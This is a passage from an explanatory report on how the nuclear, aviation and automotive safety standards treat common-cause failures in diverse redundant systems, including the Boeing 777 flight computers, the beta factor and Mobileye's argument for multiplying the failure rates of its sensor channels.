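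A simple device can still limit what the model does. If a model adjusts a valve, a mechanical stop can prevent the valve from opening too far, whatever the model's output. This works when engineers can show that every setting within the limits is safe. Tighter limits are easier to justify but restrict how useful the model can be.

Adelard is more doubtful about monitors that learn from data. A monitor meant to detect unfamiliar inputs has to learn what is familiar from the training data, so it has many of the same weaknesses as the model it checks. The model's own confidence score can't replace such a monitor. Adelard advises against treating the score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations, which rules out multiplying two models' scores to estimate how often both are wrong.

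### Common mode analysis in aviation

Aviation rules require that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Engineers show that a design meets both requirements with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Where two things must both fail, they multiply the probabilities.

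Common mode analysis checks whether failures are independent enough for their probabilities to be multiplied. It is part of ARP4761A, the 2023 edition of the aviation industry's safety assessment guidelines. Engineers list every place where the safety case relies on independence. For each, they consider possible shared causes, such as a requirement, a software component, a manufacturing process or a maintenance procedure, and either show that the design deals with the cause or change the design. Companion analyses cover equipment in the same part of the aircraft and events outside the system, such as fire or a burst tyre.

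Suppose two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours. Multiplying their failure probabilities for a one-hour flight gives a joint probability of one in ten billion, a tenth of the limit. If both computers depend on a component that fails once in 100 million hours, the true probability is about 100 times higher, or ten times the limit.

Engineers don't put a failure rate for software defects into this calculation. They assign each function and component a development assurance level, from A (most critical) to E, which sets how rigorously it must be developed. If a catastrophe would require two independent functions to fail, the developers may be able to use level B for both instead of level A. The independence claim reduces the development work required, within fixed limits, but doesn't produce a joint failure rate. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, cautions that the protection from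 dissimilar versions usually can't be measured.

### What the Boeing 777's flight computers share

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, which turn the pilots' commands into movements of the control surfaces. Each contains three separate processing units, called lanes.

| Part of the design | Different or shared? |
|---|---|
| Processors | Three types, from Intel, Motorola and AMD, with one of each in every computer |
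| Compilers | A different Ada compiler for each type of processor |
| Source code | Shared by all nine lanes |
| Requirements | Shared by all nine lanes |
| Fallback | Electronics that can bypass the flight computers, and cables to a few control surfaces |

A defect in one type of processor or one compiler would affect only one lane in each computer, and the other two could outvote it. Regehr's results with C compilers suggest that using different compilers is effective, since independently written compilers rarely seem to make the same error. A defect in the source code or the requirements would affect all nine lanes, and comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

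Boeing accepted that risk because it thought errors in the requirements would be harder to catch with separate software teams. Airbus chose diverse software for its flight controls. The 777's fallback does not run the shared source code, so it offers some protection against defects in that code. But if all nine lanes agree on a wrong command, the pilots may have to notice the problem themselves and disconnect the flight computers.

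Wrong data from a shared input can also affect computers that use different processors. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines 777 pitched up sharply after leaving Perth because a unit that measures the aircraft's motion had sent wrong acceleration data to the flight computers, which used three types of processor. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a software error had allowed the unit to use an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier.

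### Dependent failure analysis in cars

ISO 26262 (current edition 2018), the main safety standard for electronics in cars, follows a similar approach. Engineers who claim that two parts of a car are independent must analyse dependent failures, which include both common cause failures and cascading failures, where one part's failure makes another fail. They look for causes such as shared power supplies, shared software and common development errors, then show how the design prevents or controls each one.

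With a successful independence claim, engineers can develop each part less rigorously, as in aviation. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers can split a D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts and develop each to level B. Using two copies of the same software isn't enough to qualify, since both would contain any design defect.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends car safety work to AI. It covers the whole life of a dataset, from deciding what the data must contain to checking and maintaining it. Engineers can examine these steps for common causes that a conventional analysis could miss, such as the same labelling error in the training images of two perception models. Finding such a cause does not show how often both models will fail.

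### The beta factor

Hardware engineers who need a joint failure rate often use the beta factor (β), the assumed share of a channel's failures that have a common cause and therefore affect every channel. Karl Fleming, a reactor engineer, introduced it in the 1970s. For two channels that each fail with probability p, the calculation is

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The channels therefore fail together about once in 10,000 demands, almost always from a common cause.

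The method suits hardware because plants have kept failure records for large numbers of similar pumps, valves and relays over decades, so engineers can count how many failures affected several units at once. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, includes a checklist for hardware failures that scores features such as separation and diversity and gives a β between 0.5% and 10%.

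No comparable records exist for pairs of software versions or trained models. The pairs that researchers have tested differ too much in task, development and inputs to be used to estimate β for a new pair. For versions written separately, β depends on which inputs are difficult, which a checklist of differences between the versions doesn't measure.

The share can also change a lot when one model improves. In the bank example, supplier B's classifier misread 16% of the images that supplier A's first classifier misread, but 69% of the images that A's more accurate replacement misread. An engineer who kept using the 16% figure after the upgrade would have expected about six shared errors, when there were 27.

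### Mobileye's case for multiplying

Mobileye claims more from diversity than the nuclear regulators allow, because it multiplies the failure probabilities of its camera channel and its radar and lidar channel. The argument has four premises:

1. Each channel can detect the important objects without help from the other.
2. The car responds correctly if either channel detects an object.
3. The channels miss objects for different physical reasons, so they rarely miss the same one.
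4. Mobileye can therefore test each channel separately against a much easier target.

Mobileye's public case rests mainly on the physics of the sensors and on development cars that each drive with only one channel. Those cars are good evidence for the first premise, but they can't establish the third, because testers would need to know what both channels detected on the same roads at the same time.

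Different sensors can still have trouble in the same conditions. Suppose two sensor channels each miss 5% of critical objects in heavy rain and 0.05% in other conditions, and 1% of critical objects appear in heavy rain. Each channel then misses about one object in 1,000 overall. Even if rain is the only thing that links their failures, the two channels miss the same object about 25 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

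Bloomfield and colleagues found a related problem in an experimental self-driving golf cart. Its lidar was supposed to monitor the cameras' blind spot and stop the cart if anything came too close. In laboratory tests, the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or misjudged its distance, a problem that had not appeared in a fully virtual simulation. Adding a different kind of sensor therefore did not reliably cover the blind spot. The cart was an early prototype, so these results provide little evidence about Mobileye's failure rates.

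The second premise also has a drawback. A car that brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle will miss fewer real obstacles, but it will also brake for false alarms from either channel. Unnecessary hard braking can cause a crash, much as a reactor safety system can do harm by starting at the wrong time. The channels may also share a computer, a map or the software that decides how to drive, and using different sensors does not make these shared parts more reliable.

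In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed a condition weaker than exact independence. It allows the channels to fail together at most c times as often as independence predicts, for some modest number c. This caps Bishop's dependency factor at c. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 cases and c is 10, they fail together at most once in 100,000 cases.

That is a more defensible assumption, but justifying c would take a lot of data, as Gottschalk and colleagues found for the failure correlation. The choice between c and β also matters more as the channels improve:

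| Each channel fails | Joint failures if c stays at 10 | Joint failures if β stays at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 100,000 |

Making each channel ten times better reduces joint failures a hundredfold with a fixed c but only about tenfold with a fixed β.

### What the three industries demand

| | Differences between versions | Shared causes | Limit on the claim |
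|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, common position | Justify the design against 15 practices | Analyse everything in common | Extreme caution below 1 in 10,000 for one system; no high claims from several weak ones |
| Nuclear, US | Strict conditions if diversity is to exclude a failure | Analyse failures across the whole plant | May have to assume that the joint failure happens |
| Aviation | Use them to defend a claim of independence | Check each place where the safety case relies on independence | Development levels can drop only so far |
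| Cars | Use them to defend a claim of independence | Analyse common and cascading failures | Requirements can be split only in set ways |

The nuclear, aviation and automotive rules all call for an analysis of shared causes, but none generally requires a measured joint failure rate for diverse software. The nuclear regulators recommend statistical testing where practicable, but testing each system alone would not show how often the systems fail together.

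For the launch interceptor programs written by coding agents, developers could have listed different models, companies and programming languages as evidence of independence. An analysis of shared causes would have pointed to the specification and perhaps to the training data, but it might well have missed that 18 programs used the wrong circle. The US nuclear approach would not have depended on finding that mistake, because it would have required analysing what happens when all the programs are wrong.

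That approach depends on having a backup. A reactor has other safety systems and trained operators, and a failure may leave them time to act. A self-driving car may have less than a second to avoid a pedestrian both channels have missed. Mobileye therefore needs strong evidence about joint failures more than a reactor operator does, but the car standards do not require it to measure them.
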